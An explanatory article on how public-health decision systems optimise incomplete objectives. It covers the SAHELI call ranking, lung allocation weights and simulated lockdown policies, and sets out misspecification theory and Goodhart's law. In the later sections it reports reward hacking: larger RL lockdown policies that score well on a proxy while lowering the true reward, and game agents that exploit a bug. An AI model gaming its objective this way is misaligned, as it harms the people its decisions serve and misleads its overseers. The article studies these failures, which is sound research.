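# What public-health decision systems are told to maximise, and the ethical concerns they leave out

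## What a health decision system is told to do

A public-health decision system is a procedure that uses data about a population to make a choice, such as which patients a nurse visits, who is first in line for a donor lung, how much money a district receives, or whether schools stay open next week. Some are learning algorithms, and others are formulas that a committee could work through on paper. In both cases, someone has chosen what to count, and the system compares the available decisions by that count and selects the one with the highest total.

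People want more from public health than a single count can measure. They want the sick to get better and scarce care to be shared fairly, and they object to restrictions they weren't consulted about. A system can maximise its count and still do badly on all of these because nobody included them in its objective.

### A clinic that can phone 100 households

A clinic might have 5,000 registered households but only enough staff to phone 100 of them a week. The calls remind people to take their tablets, attend appointments and have their children vaccinated. The clinic has to decide which households to call.

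The clinic wants healthy families, but it can't measure health every week, so it counts hospital admissions instead. It estimates how many admissions a call to each household would prevent over the next year, and tries to make the total as large as possible. That total is the *objective*, the numerical score that the designers want the system to maximise. Admissions are a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. The *optimiser* is the procedure that searches for the decisions with the highest score. Here it only sorts the list and takes the top 100, but elsewhere it may be a neural network that trains for days. The limit of 100 calls is a *constraint*, which decisions must respect even if breaking it would raise the score. The result is a *policy*: every Monday, phone the 100 households with the highest estimates. Engineers use "policy" for any rule that sets what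 to do in each situation, which is different from the government policy a minister announces.

Suppose the clinic also cares about missed vaccinations and values five catch-up vaccinations as much as one prevented admission, giving each vaccination a *weight* of 0.2. A call to household A would prevent 0.05 admissions on average and do nothing else, so A scores 0.05. A call to household B would prevent only 0.02 admissions on average but also lead to 0.2 catch-up vaccinations, so B scores 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.06 and gets the call. If the clinic halves the weight to 0.1, B's score drops to 0.04 and A gets the call instead, even though nothing about either household has changed.

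The clinic is invented, but a much larger version of it exists. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, a system for the Indian charity ARMMAN. The charity sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. Roughly 22% of the women drop out within three months, so health workers also make live calls to keep them listening. *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025) reports that the programme has about 200,000 mothers at any one time and staff for 1,000 live calls a week, so calling everyone once would take nearly four years.

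SAHELI scores a mother 1 for each week in which she listens to at least one automated message for more than 30 seconds, and 0 for any other week. It aims to maximise the total score over the long run. For each mother, it estimates four probabilities that she will listen next week, one for each combination of whether she listened this week and whether a health worker calls her. It uses these to calculate a priority score called the Whittle index, which is the smallest hypothetical bonus for not calling her that would make calling and not calling equally valuable. A high index therefore means that a call would make a big difference. Each week, health workers call the mothers with the highest scores.

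One of the field trials shows how much the choice of objective can affect results. Verma and colleagues split 9,000 mothers into three groups. One group got no live calls, and the other two each got 300 a week for six weeks. The same kind of predictive model chose who to call in both groups, but with a different training objective in each. Compared with no calls, the model trained to forecast listening as accurately as possible cut the cumulative loss of listening by 10%, while the one trained directly to maximise the listening its call lists would produce cut it by 31%.

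Listening is only a proxy for health. In a later study of 34,453 mothers, interviewers completed 1,554 interviews about the women's habits after the birth, without knowing which group each woman was in. The average score for still taking calcium was 0.306 among women whom the system had picked and health workers had called, against 0.244 among similar women who were not called. The gap for iron was nearly as large but not statistically significant (p = 0.098). This is decent evidence that listening and health improve together, although it rests on what women reported over the phone.

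### Which systems are in use

SAHELI is one of the scores that rank people for extra care. American hospitals routinely use such scores to flag high-risk patients for follow-up, and SAHELI went live in April 2022 as part of a research project that ended in summer 2025.

Allocation formulas are in use too, and some have published weights. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the US agency that oversees transplants, publishes the formula for lungs, which gives every candidate a score out of 100 for each lung on offer. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* sets out the earlier weights: 25 points for how long the candidate would survive without a transplant, 25 for expected survival five years after one, 15 for biology that makes a match hard to find, 25 for "patient access" (being a child, or having once donated an organ) and 10 for placement efficiency,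 which mostly means distance. HRSA then found that more organs were going to people out of the proper order, and that the rise coincided with the introduction of this points system in 2023. The board of the national transplant network responded by raising placement efficiency to 15 points and shrinking everything else in proportion, so that each 25 became 23.6. This could change the order of two candidates even if neither one's health had changed. HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms that the new weights are in use.

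A similar score for hearts is still at the research stage. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) reports that Grace Lyden and colleagues built an urgency score from five laboratory values and four kinds of device, then replayed the offers of 45,530 donor hearts. Their score put sicker people at the top of the list, where the first person had a 15.7% risk of dying within six weeks without a transplant, compared with 11.2% under the present rules. This result doesn't settle whether the sickest should come first. The designers of the lung formula chose not to rank by urgency alone, and gave nearly a quarter of the points to survival after the transplant.

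Formulas for allocating health funding are long established. The English health service currently uses a "weighted capitation" formula, which allocates a set amount per person, adjusted for need (NHS England, *Technical guide to allocation formulae and convergence for 2026/27 allocations*, 2025). Learning systems for allocating vaccines are at the research stage. *Empowering Epidemic Response* (Liu, Liu and Liu, 2026) reviews one that, in a simulation, divides a daily supply of doses among a city's zones to limit new infections and deaths.

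Researchers also use simulated epidemics to apply reinforcement learning to lockdowns, because they can't let a program experiment on a real country. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out decisions, receives a score at each step, and gradually shifts towards the decisions that score higher. The formula for that score is the *reward function*, which is the objective in another form. Bolshov and Chumachenko (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control*, reviewed 13 such studies and found no live use in any of them. They report that the learned policies beat hand-written rules and past government measures, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers also supplied the simulator and the reward function. Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues (2025), in *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19*,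 got a similar result with intensive-care data from England. Over 300 simulated days, their policies put far less load on the wards than the government's actual measures did.

Eleven of the 13 reward functions weigh the severity of the epidemic against social or economic costs, mostly in a crude way, by subtracting points for the length or strictness of a lockdown. In one study that Liu and colleagues describe, the reward function subtracts 1.0 for each day that a region spends in lockdown, 1.0 for each infection and 2.5 for each death. Taken literally, one death matters as much as locking down one region for two and a half days, a trade-off that a parliament seems unlikely to approve. The choice of weights also affects which policy the system chooses. In a simulator that Bolshov and Chumachenko report on, giving priority to health or the economy led to strict lockdowns until infections fell,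 while giving priority to psychological strain led to hardly any restrictions.

One well-known case of reinforcement learning in the field is a system nicknamed Eva, which the Greek authorities used during the COVID-19 pandemic to choose which travellers to test at 40 border crossings. As Liu and colleagues explain, Eva sorted travellers into types, sent more tests to the types with more infections so far, and reserved some for types with few results. It decided only who was swabbed, and its objective was to find as many infected travellers without symptoms as possible.

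Language models that advise officials are the least settled kind. An official can question a chatbot at any time, but formal arrangements are mostly still proposals. *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making* (Campbell, Oyefolu and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI support for American governors and other elected officials in an emergency, with humans keeping the final say, and illustrates the plan with an imagined case. *The Emergence of AI in Public Health Is Calling for Operational Ethics* (Chassang, Béranger and Rial-Sebbag, 2025) likewise describes public health as just starting to develop and deploy these tools. Nobody writes a formula for the health decision when a language model is used. Whatever weight the model gives to lives against livelihoods comes from its training, and no official can look that weight up in a table the way a lung patient can.

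### What people want besides more health

Medical ethics has four principles for treating a patient: respect the patient's choices, do good, avoid harm and be just. Chassang and colleagues explain why these are not enough for public health. A doctor treats one identifiable person, who can refuse, whereas a health agency acts on a whole population, and what helps the group may seriously harm some individuals. The American Public Health Association's code of ethics accordingly includes equity, civil liberties and public engagement alongside health and safety.

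So even a good measure of total health is only part of what an objective would need. (Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY: a year of life multiplied by a health-quality score between 0 and 1.) Five other considerations matter here:

- Fair distribution. Two call lists can prevent the same number of admissions, one of them across the whole town and the other in its two richest streets. The totals are equal, so the clinic's objective ranks the lists equally.
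- Individual claims. A person can have a claim on help that doesn't depend on the sum. The lung formula gives points to people who once donated an organ themselves. Those points repay a debt and have nothing to do with who will live longest.
- Proportionate restriction. A limit on people's freedom should be no harsher than the health gain justifies, and if a milder measure would do the job then the milder measure comes first.
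- Consent. A patient can refuse tablets, but nobody can individually opt out of a lockdown. Consent has to take a collective form, through consultation and open debate.
- Decisions by those entitled to make them. Campbell and colleagues point out that in the United States only elected officials hold some of the emergency powers, and that they answer politically for the outcome. A software supplier does not.

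Designers can build some of these concerns into a system as extra terms in the objective or as constraints. Entitlement to decide is harder to include because it concerns who writes the formula. In the case of the lung weights, the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, says the transplant network's own lung committee unanimously opposed moving points to travel efficiency, fearing that more of the most urgent patients would die waiting. The board went ahead anyway, without the customary public comment beforehand. Someone could agree that 15 points for efficiency is the right number and still object to how the board made the decision.

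Bavli and Galea (2024), in *Key considerations in the adoption of Artificial Intelligence in public health*, group similar concerns about AI under four headings. The first is omission. A campaign against teenage vaping, for example, will miss something important if the data contain nothing about how manufacturers market to teenagers. The second is trade-offs. A universal speed limit of 25 miles per hour would save many lives, yet most communities want to travel faster than that, and an AI system may or may not count that preference. The third is conflicting inputs, as when residents want something that health experts consider risky, such as giving birth in a community clinic without staff trained for emergencies. Bavli and Galea think such conflicts need people who go and listen. The fourth covers values, bias and accountability. A chatbot's leanings can come from its training data, the people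 who rated its answers or its filters, and it is unclear who should be held responsible for a bad government policy that followed its advice.

These are questions rather than findings, because they come from a short commentary by Bavli and Galea. The "omission" it describes is also mostly missing data. A team could buy the missing records of vaping advertisements, but more data would not make the speed-limit problem easier, since data on speed and death are already plentiful. That problem needs a decision about how much people's time and wishes should count.

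### Failing at the objective, or succeeding at it

Campbell and colleagues imagine a system that fails at its own objective. A state health department uses a model to forecast demand for hospital beds during the flu season. Halfway through the season, a more severe strain appears, and the model underestimates demand because it learned from milder years. Epidemiologists notice within 48 hours and correct the figures by hand. Everyone agrees on what the forecast was for, but it was wrong. Software bugs, out-of-date phone numbers at the clinic, and epidemic simulators that get people's behaviour wrong are failures of the same kind.

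The same article also mentions, under the heading of bias, a commercial algorithm that used health care spending as a measure of need, in a country that spends less on Black patients. Grouping this with the data problems seems a mistake, because such an algorithm could predict spending perfectly and still rank the wrong people highest.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the complaint would remain if the system had perfect data and flawless code. At the clinic, these would resolve complaints about old phone numbers, but not about households whose adults work long shifts and never answer during office hours. The system correctly estimates that calling these households prevents almost nothing, so the staff never ring them. This is *misspecification*, a difference between the stated objective and what people want that changes which decisions come out best. A simulated lockdown policy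 that disregards public anger because its score omits it is misspecified in the same way.

SAHELI's index also has this feature. It depends on how much a call would change a mother's listening, so a mother who would probably not resume listening after a call ranks low, however badly she needs the advice. Finding out how many women this affects would require data.

Real cases can have gaps in both the data and the objective. The clinic might never have recorded who works shifts, but filling in the records would not by itself get those households a call. The list would already pass an accuracy check, since every estimate on it is right, and a better statistician would only confirm that phoning those households is a waste of a call under the clinic's objective.

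## Why an optimiser gives up what its objective leaves out

The clinic's shift-working households miss out on calls but keep any help they already had. An optimiser can also take existing help away, and it tends to do so when that help uses staff or money that could raise the score elsewhere.

### A programme that counts only nearby visits

Suppose a programme has enough nurses to make 100 home visits a week, x to households near the clinic and y to remote ones. So far it makes only 20 of each, because most of its nurses are new. Its contract requires at least one remote visit a week.

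The district cares about both groups, and the first few visits to either group do more good than later ones. A simple formula with this property is

true value = ln x + ln y

where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the visits to either group adds 0.69, whether that means going from 10 to 20 or from 40 to 80. The programme's objective, though, counts only x, perhaps because nurses can't upload records from villages without a phone signal.

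| Stage | Nearby visits (the proxy) | Remote visits | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 5.99 |
| No idle nurses left | 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| Ten remote visits cancelled | 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| Sixteen cancelled | 96 | 4 | 5.95 |
| Contract minimum | 99 | 1 | 4.60 |

Idle nurses make the first 60 extra visits, so nobody loses anything and the true value rises with the proxy score. After that, the only way to add a nearby visit is to cancel a remote one. The first such swap adds 0.012 to the true value through the nearby visit and removes 0.051 through the remote one, but the score includes only the nearby gain. By 96 nearby visits, the district is worse off than before the optimiser started, but the score is still rising, so the optimiser continues to 99. The programme never reaches the best plan, 50 visits to each group, which has a true value of 7.82.

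At 80 and 20, the score had quadrupled and the remote households had lost nothing, because the programme had nurses to spare. A manager who reviewed the programme then might naturally have concluded that the objective was sound, even though it was the same objective as at 99.

### The general result

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of this for any number of things that people value. They assume the following:

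- The state of the world is a list of L quantities, called attributes, and people prefer more of each.
- Every attribute has a floor that it cannot go below.
- The attributes compete for a shared limit. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C goes up whenever any attribute goes up. For the nurses, C is x + y − 100.
- The proxy depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and it goes up with each of them.
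- The optimiser moves through possible states until the proxy is as high as it can go. It may take any route.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. Suppose the process had settled with one missing attribute still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly would free some room under the shared limit, which the optimiser could use to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. The proxy would then go up, so the process can't have settled.

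This proof holds no matter how much people value the missing attribute, so even a highly valued one ends up at its floor. Including nearly every attribute does not help much, since optimising an objective that covers 49 out of 50 still sends the fiftieth to its floor.

Whether this is a disaster depends on how bad things are at the floor. By Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem, for any level of true value, however low, optimising the proxy will eventually push true value to that level or below it if the floor of some missing attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when the problem meets a condition called compactness, which means roughly that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

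Diminishing returns can make a problem compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the change in true value per unit of the shared limit used on it. When the nearby group gets 80 visits and the remote group gets 20, one more visit is worth about 0.0125 to the nearby group and 0.05 to the remote group. If sensitivities keep falling towards zero as attributes grow, and a couple of technical conditions hold, the problem is compact. The optimiser then keeps increasing attributes whose sensitivity is falling by reducing attributes whose sensitivity is rising.

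Designers struggle to write an objective that includes everything people care about. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the task to drafting a contract, since both require someone to turn a broad aim into terms that another party will act on. Economists have long accepted that real contracts are incomplete. Drafters make mistakes, some terms are impractical to enforce, and thinking through every eventuality takes too much effort. Objectives are incomplete for much the same reasons, and also because things like community well-being are hard to measure.

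NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). Its reviewers were more positive than not, but the meta-review records doubts about how far the results apply to real settings and how transparent the conditions are. The first reviewer's paraphrase of the theorem was, roughly, that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if it can reach an arbitrarily bad region. The theorem is less surprising in this form, and the practical question becomes whether such a region exists.

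### What a floor changes

If the nurses' contract required ten remote visits a week instead of one, the optimiser would stop at 10 remote visits and 90 others. The true value there is 6.80, below the best plan's value but well above the starting value of 5.99. The district would gain from the optimisation even though the objective is as incomplete as before.

Neth's main complaint about the second theorem, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, is that it shows only that optimising a proxy would be harmful if the floors were low, and they may not be. Neth also thinks the compactness condition excludes too much, because it can't hold if there is any limit to how bad things can get. Public health usually has such a limit, since the number of deaths in a district can't exceed its population. Taken literally, the theorem doesn't cover objectives with a limit like this, although optimising a proxy can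 still do harm there.

Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor today, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Given the first theorem, optimising the proxy must then lead to a worse state than today's. With a contract minimum of one remote visit, the programme can reach at most 4.60 at the floor, below today's 5.99, so Actual Balance holds and optimising the proxy does harm. With a minimum of ten, the programme can reach 6.80 at the floor, so Actual Balance fails.

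A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that some missing attribute is above its floor in the best possible state. It holds under both contracts, because the best plan has 50 remote visits. Maximising the proxy therefore misses the best plan and leaves the district worse off, by about 1.0 under one contract and 3.2 under the other.

Actual Balance seems the more useful of Neth's conditions because officials can check it without a formula for true value. They only have to judge whether the district would be worse off than it is now if remote visits fell to the legal minimum and all the freed time went to nearby households. They don't have to estimate how much worse off it would be.

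Both theorems concern where the process ends, and Neth is clear that they do not cover how fast it gets there. If the programme added one nearby visit a week, it would spend more than a year improving matters and then about four months undoing the improvement. An annual review might well take place while matters were still improving.

### Three kinds of misspecification

Leaving an attribute out is one of several ways an objective can differ from what people want. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) distinguish three kinds of difference between a proxy and the *true reward*, the score that an experiment's designers define as what people really want.

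In *misweighting*, the proxy covers the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. For example, a lockdown score might count both infections and business closures but subtract too little for infections. The damage from a wrong weight depends on the shape of the formula. Suppose the nurses' programme used ln x + 0.25 ln y, which values remote households at a quarter of what it should. The optimiser would stop at 80 nearby visits and 20 remote ones, because beyond that even an undervalued remote visit adds more to the score than another nearby one. The true value would be 7.38, not far below the best. But if the score were x + 0.25y, every swap of a remote visit for a nearby one would gain 0.75, and the optimiser would go to 99 and 1, exactly as if the score left out remote visits. The lockdown reward that Liu and colleagues describe has this straight-line form, with fixed deductions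 for each infection, death and day of lockdown.

An *ontological* misspecification uses a different quantity to capture the same idea. One of Pan and colleagues' simulators doses insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The proxy is the medical risk from the patient's blood sugar. The true reward is the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits, for someone who struggles to pay for insulin. Both are reasonable interpretations of "a good treatment plan", but they can lead to different doses.

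In *scope* misspecification, the objective measures the right quantity but over too small an area or too short a time. Pan and colleagues' example is a city that monitors traffic only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. A health authority could make the same mistake by counting infections caught in hospitals but not in nursing homes. It could then improve its figures by discharging infectious patients early.

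The boundaries between these categories are blurry. Pan and colleagues treat a lockdown score without political cost as ontological, but it could equally be a misweighting with a weight of zero. The nurses' objective gives remote visits a weight of zero, and its scope is also too narrow. The labels are probably most useful as prompts for checking whether an objective has the right weights, measures the right quantity and has a wide enough scope. They don't predict the damage; of the nine proxies that Pan and colleagues tried, five led to a lower true reward and four did not.

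### When an omission does no harm

Every objective leaves out a great deal, so pointing out that something is missing doesn't establish much by itself. In several situations, the omission makes no difference.

One exception is when the omitted thing doesn't compete with the score for resources. If a separate charity paid for the remote visits and its nurses couldn't work anywhere else, cancelling a remote visit would free nothing, so the optimiser would have no reason to do it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a related result. If the optimiser must keep every missing attribute at its current level, and the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly given those levels, then any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. For the nurses, this means stopping at 80 and 20. They acknowledge that it's hard to hold a large and partly unknown set of attributes constant. In real health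 services, separate budgets help to do this for as long as they stay separate.

Omitting something is also harmless if it improves along with the score. A programme that counts only the infections it prevents among vaccinated children will also protect some of their grandparents. Listening and taking calcium are linked in this way in the SAHELI programme. But evidence of such a link usually comes from decisions that people have already made, and an optimiser may choose different ones. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn more generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a positive correlation between a proxy and a target doesn't show that maximising the proxy maximises the target. The nurses' programme illustrates this. In its records from 20 to 80 nearby visits, the proxy and the true value never move in opposite directions.

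Sometimes it is right to reduce the omitted attribute to its minimum. Neth gives a case in which one attribute is always worth twice as much as another, takes the same resources to provide and has no diminishing returns. If remote visits were like that, a programme that counted only remote visits would rightly cancel all the nearby ones. The first theorem still applies in full, but the result does no harm.

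Finally, a score can differ from what people want without changing which decision comes out best. Sienicki and Sienicki's paper is mostly about much larger dangers, but its reasoning on this point applies generally. If the score equals the true value multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, the ranking of policies stays the same. The phone clinic could leave out the cost of calls, for example, because it makes 100 calls at the same cost each, whichever list it uses. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore count an objective as defective only if at least one of the policies with the highest score is unacceptable. If the clinic's town-wide list and its rich-streets list tie for the top score, the objective is defective even if the system happens to choose the fairer list.

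If a score is nearly right for every available policy, choosing the policy with the highest score can lead to only a small loss. Suppose an agency compares five plans for distributing vaccines, and its score misjudges no plan by more than 10 QALYs. The plan with the highest score can then be at most 20 QALYs worse than the best one, because the score can overrate the chosen plan by at most 10 and underrate the best plan by at most 10. In general, an error of at most ε on every available policy leads to a loss of at most 2ε. But an error that is small on the plans people have tried may be large on the plan that the optimiser finds. The bound also measures loss by the agency's own idea of value, so it doesn't account for a plan breaking a rule that this idea leaves out.

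### Goodhart's law

The pattern in the nurses' table is an example of *Goodhart's law*, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the original version in the 1970s while discussing British monetary policy. The usual wording is too strong as a universal law, since nearby visits were the programme's target from the first week and remained a good measure until there were no idle nurses left.

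Sienicki and Sienicki summarise several ways a measure can go bad, drawn from earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant, and each has a counterpart in a health programme. Selection can favour errors. If a clinic ranks 5,000 households by estimated benefit, many of those at the top will have estimates that are too high by chance. The optimiser can also reach a range where an old relationship no longer holds, as it does beyond 80 nearby visits. Acting on a measure can break its link with the goal. Good clinics may have full waiting rooms, but booking needless appointments doesn't make a bad clinic good. People also adapt to targets, so a nurse under pressure may record a farm on the edge of town as "nearby".

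The first of these gets worse as the optimiser searches harder. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) includes a synthetic experiment in which a program draws N possible actions and takes the one with the highest score. The experimenters inflated the scores of a few poor actions that the program would rarely draw. As N grew, the average score of the chosen action kept rising. With enough inflation, the true value rose and then fell, because a program that draws more actions is more likely to draw an overrated one. The nurses' table shows the same rise and fall, but this experiment had no shared budget.

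### Do the arguments about catastrophe apply to a health agency?

Some researchers draw much more alarming conclusions from this kind of reasoning, mainly about AI systems far more capable than anything that allocates nurses.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's preferences an objective has to contain before a very capable agent can safely pursue it. In their model, the designer fixes the objective in advance, and it scores outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected score. Marklund and colleagues also assume that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, or about which outcomes are achievable. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold, which they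 set no higher than what the best policy chosen in complete ignorance would achieve. Under these assumptions, avoiding catastrophe requires

information ≥ (1 / attainability) × D

Attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most achievable outcome if it tried. D measures the gap between the safety threshold and the value of optimising an arbitrary objective, and corresponds roughly to the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The formula divides by attainability because a single safe outcome will probably be impossible, so the objective also has to identify enough alternatives.

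Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, on a scale where the best outcome scores 1, and an arbitrary objective achieves about 0.01. D is then about 2.3 bits. If the agent can bring about some outcome half the time, the objective needs at least 4.7 bits of information, which is very little. If no outcome has a better chance than one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits. Marklund and colleagues illustrate the second case with a coding agent whose outcomes are whole histories of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that its objective might need millions or billions of terabytes.

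A health agency with a handful of options looks more like the first sort. If what matters is whether the hospitals cope, and the agency can usually ensure that they do, attainability is high and the bound is tiny. Two histories of an epidemic that differ by a single infection are almost equally good, and the theorem assumes that this doesn't happen. It therefore doesn't apply directly to individual histories, even though there are countless possible ones and each is very unlikely. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of equally good outcomes. They argue that for the coding agent a whole group would be about as hard to attain as a single outcome, which seems much less plausible for "the hospitals cope".

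Their idea that an incompetent system is safe doesn't transfer well either. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, but an agency that opened and closed schools at random would do a lot of damage. None of this shows that the agency's objective is safe. The formula gives only a minimum amount of information, and an objective can contain far more than that and still leave out the remote villages.

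Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, however little information the objective contains, there is a proxy that does better than acting in ignorance if it is optimised by some limited amount. For the nurses, that would mean stopping at around 80. The theorem doesn't help anyone find the right stopping point.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that training never fully achieves its objective, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and the search stops early. They add that nobody can turn human intentions into an exact formula, so there will always be a discrepancy between the goal and the proxy being optimised. Strong optimisation stays useful if the goal has a heavier *tail* than the discrepancy, meaning that extreme values are more common in it, because the highest-scoring options are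 then mostly good. If the discrepancy has the heavier tail, those options are mostly mistakes, and further optimisation can make things worse without limit. This result comes from other researchers' theorems, which prove it for particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and that nobody can tell in advance when optimisation will start to do harm, so developers should limit how far they optimise.

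Parts of this apply to a small health system. The phone clinic sorts its list perfectly, so it has no search error, but its estimates come from finite data. The question about tails therefore matters in practice for the clinic too, since households may be at the top of the list because calls help them unusually much or because their estimates are unusually wrong. The unlimited decline does not carry over, because a fixed set of options has a largest possible error, so Sienicki and Sienicki's bound of twice that error applies. However, the agency may not know how large the error is, and it cannot find out if nobody records remote visits.

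An agency with five options can also write down the likely consequences of each and ask people what they think, which the designers of a general-purpose system cannot do. This only works while the list is short. An agency that can tighten, relax or keep its restrictions each day has three options every morning, but about 4.8 million possible sequences over a fortnight. No committee can read through that many, but an optimiser can search them for the sequence that scores best on the considerations the agency remembered to include.

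## A lockdown policy trained without political cost

Researchers at Sony AI and two universities built a simulated town whose government has those same three options every day. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020) uses it to train lockdown policies that protect the hospital at the lowest economic cost. Pan and colleagues later trained policies in the same simulator with an objective that ignores how the public reacts. Some of these policies did very well on health and the economy but badly on the true reward, which includes the public's reaction.

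### The simulated town

The town has 1,000 people in 300 homes, five offices, one school, a few shops and hair salons, and a hospital with room for ten critically ill patients. Children spend eight hours a day at school, working-age adults go to work, and people shop once a week and get a haircut once a month. Each hour, the program randomly selects which people in each building come into contact.

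The infection model is a version of a standard one called SEIR, after its four states: susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered. Kompella and colleagues added states for people who need hospital care and people who die. Each contact with an infectious person carries a chance *a* of catching the virus. This averages 3% and varies from one infectious person to another. If it were the same for all of them, someone with *n* such contacts in a day would catch the virus with probability

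1 − (1 − a)^n

With five contacts, that comes to 14%. Masks multiply *a* by 0.6, which brings the figure down to about 9%.

The government has five stages of restriction and can move by at most one stage a day.

| Stage | Rules | Closures | Charge per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 0 |
| 1 | Stay home if sick, good hygiene, gatherings of at most 50 | None | 0.0125 |
| 2 | As stage 1, plus masks, 30% fewer contacts, gatherings of at most 25 | School, hair salons | 0.035 |
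| 3 | As stage 2, but 50% fewer contacts and no gatherings | School, hair salons | 0.065 |
| 4 | As stage 3, but 70% fewer contacts | School, hair salons, offices, retail shops | 0.1 |

The government sees the current stage and daily totals from testing, but not who is infected. Testing covers 2% of people without symptoms, 30% of those with symptoms and everyone who is critically ill, and a few results are wrong. The government therefore underestimates the size of the epidemic, and its information is a little out of date.

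The original reward function for each day is

reward = −0.4 × (critical patients beyond capacity ÷ capacity) − 0.1 × (stage ÷ 4)^1.5 − 0.02 × (stages moved)

The middle term produces the penalties in the table, and the last one discourages frequent changes. With 15 critical patients and ten beds, the hospital term subtracts 0.2, the same as two days at stage 4. With nine patients it subtracts nothing, so nine critical patients score the same as none. Kompella and colleagues call their scale of stage penalties arbitrary and say that real policymakers would replace it with actual economic costs.

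If the government does nothing, everyone in the town catches the virus, and infections peak around day 25. The best hand-written rule moves to stage 4 once ten people are infected, stays there for 30 days, and then steps down one stage every ten days. The learned policy beat this rule on every measure the team compared over 30 runs, and also worked well in a town of 10,000.

All of this happened in a simulator, and many of its settings, including how often people meet in each kind of building, are the team's best guesses. The team set the virus's infectiousness so that deaths peak after about 30 days, as they did in Sweden. Simulated people comply with the rules 99% of the time, whatever the stage and however few people are ill, so the simulated government can't lose the public's cooperation.

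### Larger networks, lower true reward

In Pan and colleagues' lockdown task, the true reward combines health, the economy and *political cost*, a penalty for tightening restrictions when few people are visibly ill. Their proxy reward leaves out only political cost. They trained policies on the proxy and then scored them on both rewards.

Each policy is a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that training sets. A network with more parameters can represent more complicated rules, so Pan and colleagues used the number of parameters as their main measure of how hard a system optimises. Across their simulators, they varied this number by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

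In the lockdown task, larger networks got higher proxy scores and lower true rewards. At a certain size, the true reward dropped sharply because the policy had started to behave differently. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*, by analogy with water freezing.

The larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. This scored very well on the proxy reward but poorly on the true reward, because the government was imposing rules before the public could see a reason for them.

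Scoring well on a proxy while doing badly on the true reward is called *reward hacking*. Sometimes it involves exploiting a bug. Some of Pan and colleagues' game-playing agents, for example, found a bug that froze their plane at the start of a level, where it could score well by never firing a shot. The lockdown policy didn't exploit a bug. Acting early against an epidemic works better than acting late, at least in this simulator, and the objective contained no reason to wait.

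Because the change is so sharp, such problems are hard to catch in a pilot. An agency that tested several small networks and saw a steady true reward would have wrongly expected the same from a large one. The evidence is fairly thin, though, because it comes from one simulator and a small set of policies. Thirteen of these policies were used to test detectors for bad policies, and a member of the team had labelled six of the 13 problematic. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that a larger network isn't always more capable.

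The researchers therefore tried other measures of optimising power. For the lockdown task, they raised the rate of random testing, which gives the policy better data on the epidemic. The proxy score stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly. This is odd, since health agencies normally want more testing, but it makes sense if better data let the policy spot an outbreak and respond to it before anyone else has noticed. A drop this small is weak evidence by itself.

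To check whether the proxy was simply a poor match for the true reward, Pan and colleagues ran each policy 30 times and calculated the correlation between the two scores. For the lockdown task, the correlation was positive both for policies that had barely begun training and for fully trained ones. It was generally lower after training, but still high.

As with the nurses' programme, this doesn't make the proxy safe to maximise. Suppose a policy tightens too early exactly once in every run and loses 6 points of true reward each time. The epidemic unfolds differently in each run, but the true reward is always 6 points below the proxy score, so the two are perfectly correlated. Correlation measures whether the scores vary together across runs of one policy, but an agency choosing between policies needs to know whether both scores put those policies in the same order.

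Pan and colleagues also tested a proxy that included all three considerations but gave too little weight to health. The true reward didn't fall as the networks grew, and behaviour didn't change suddenly. They don't explain this in detail, but one plausible explanation is that the proxy still contained the political penalty, so tightening restrictions early never became advantageous. The result shows that larger networks did no worse than smaller ones, but not that either did as well as a policy trained on the right weights, so it doesn't show that underweighting health is generally safe.

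### The two formulas

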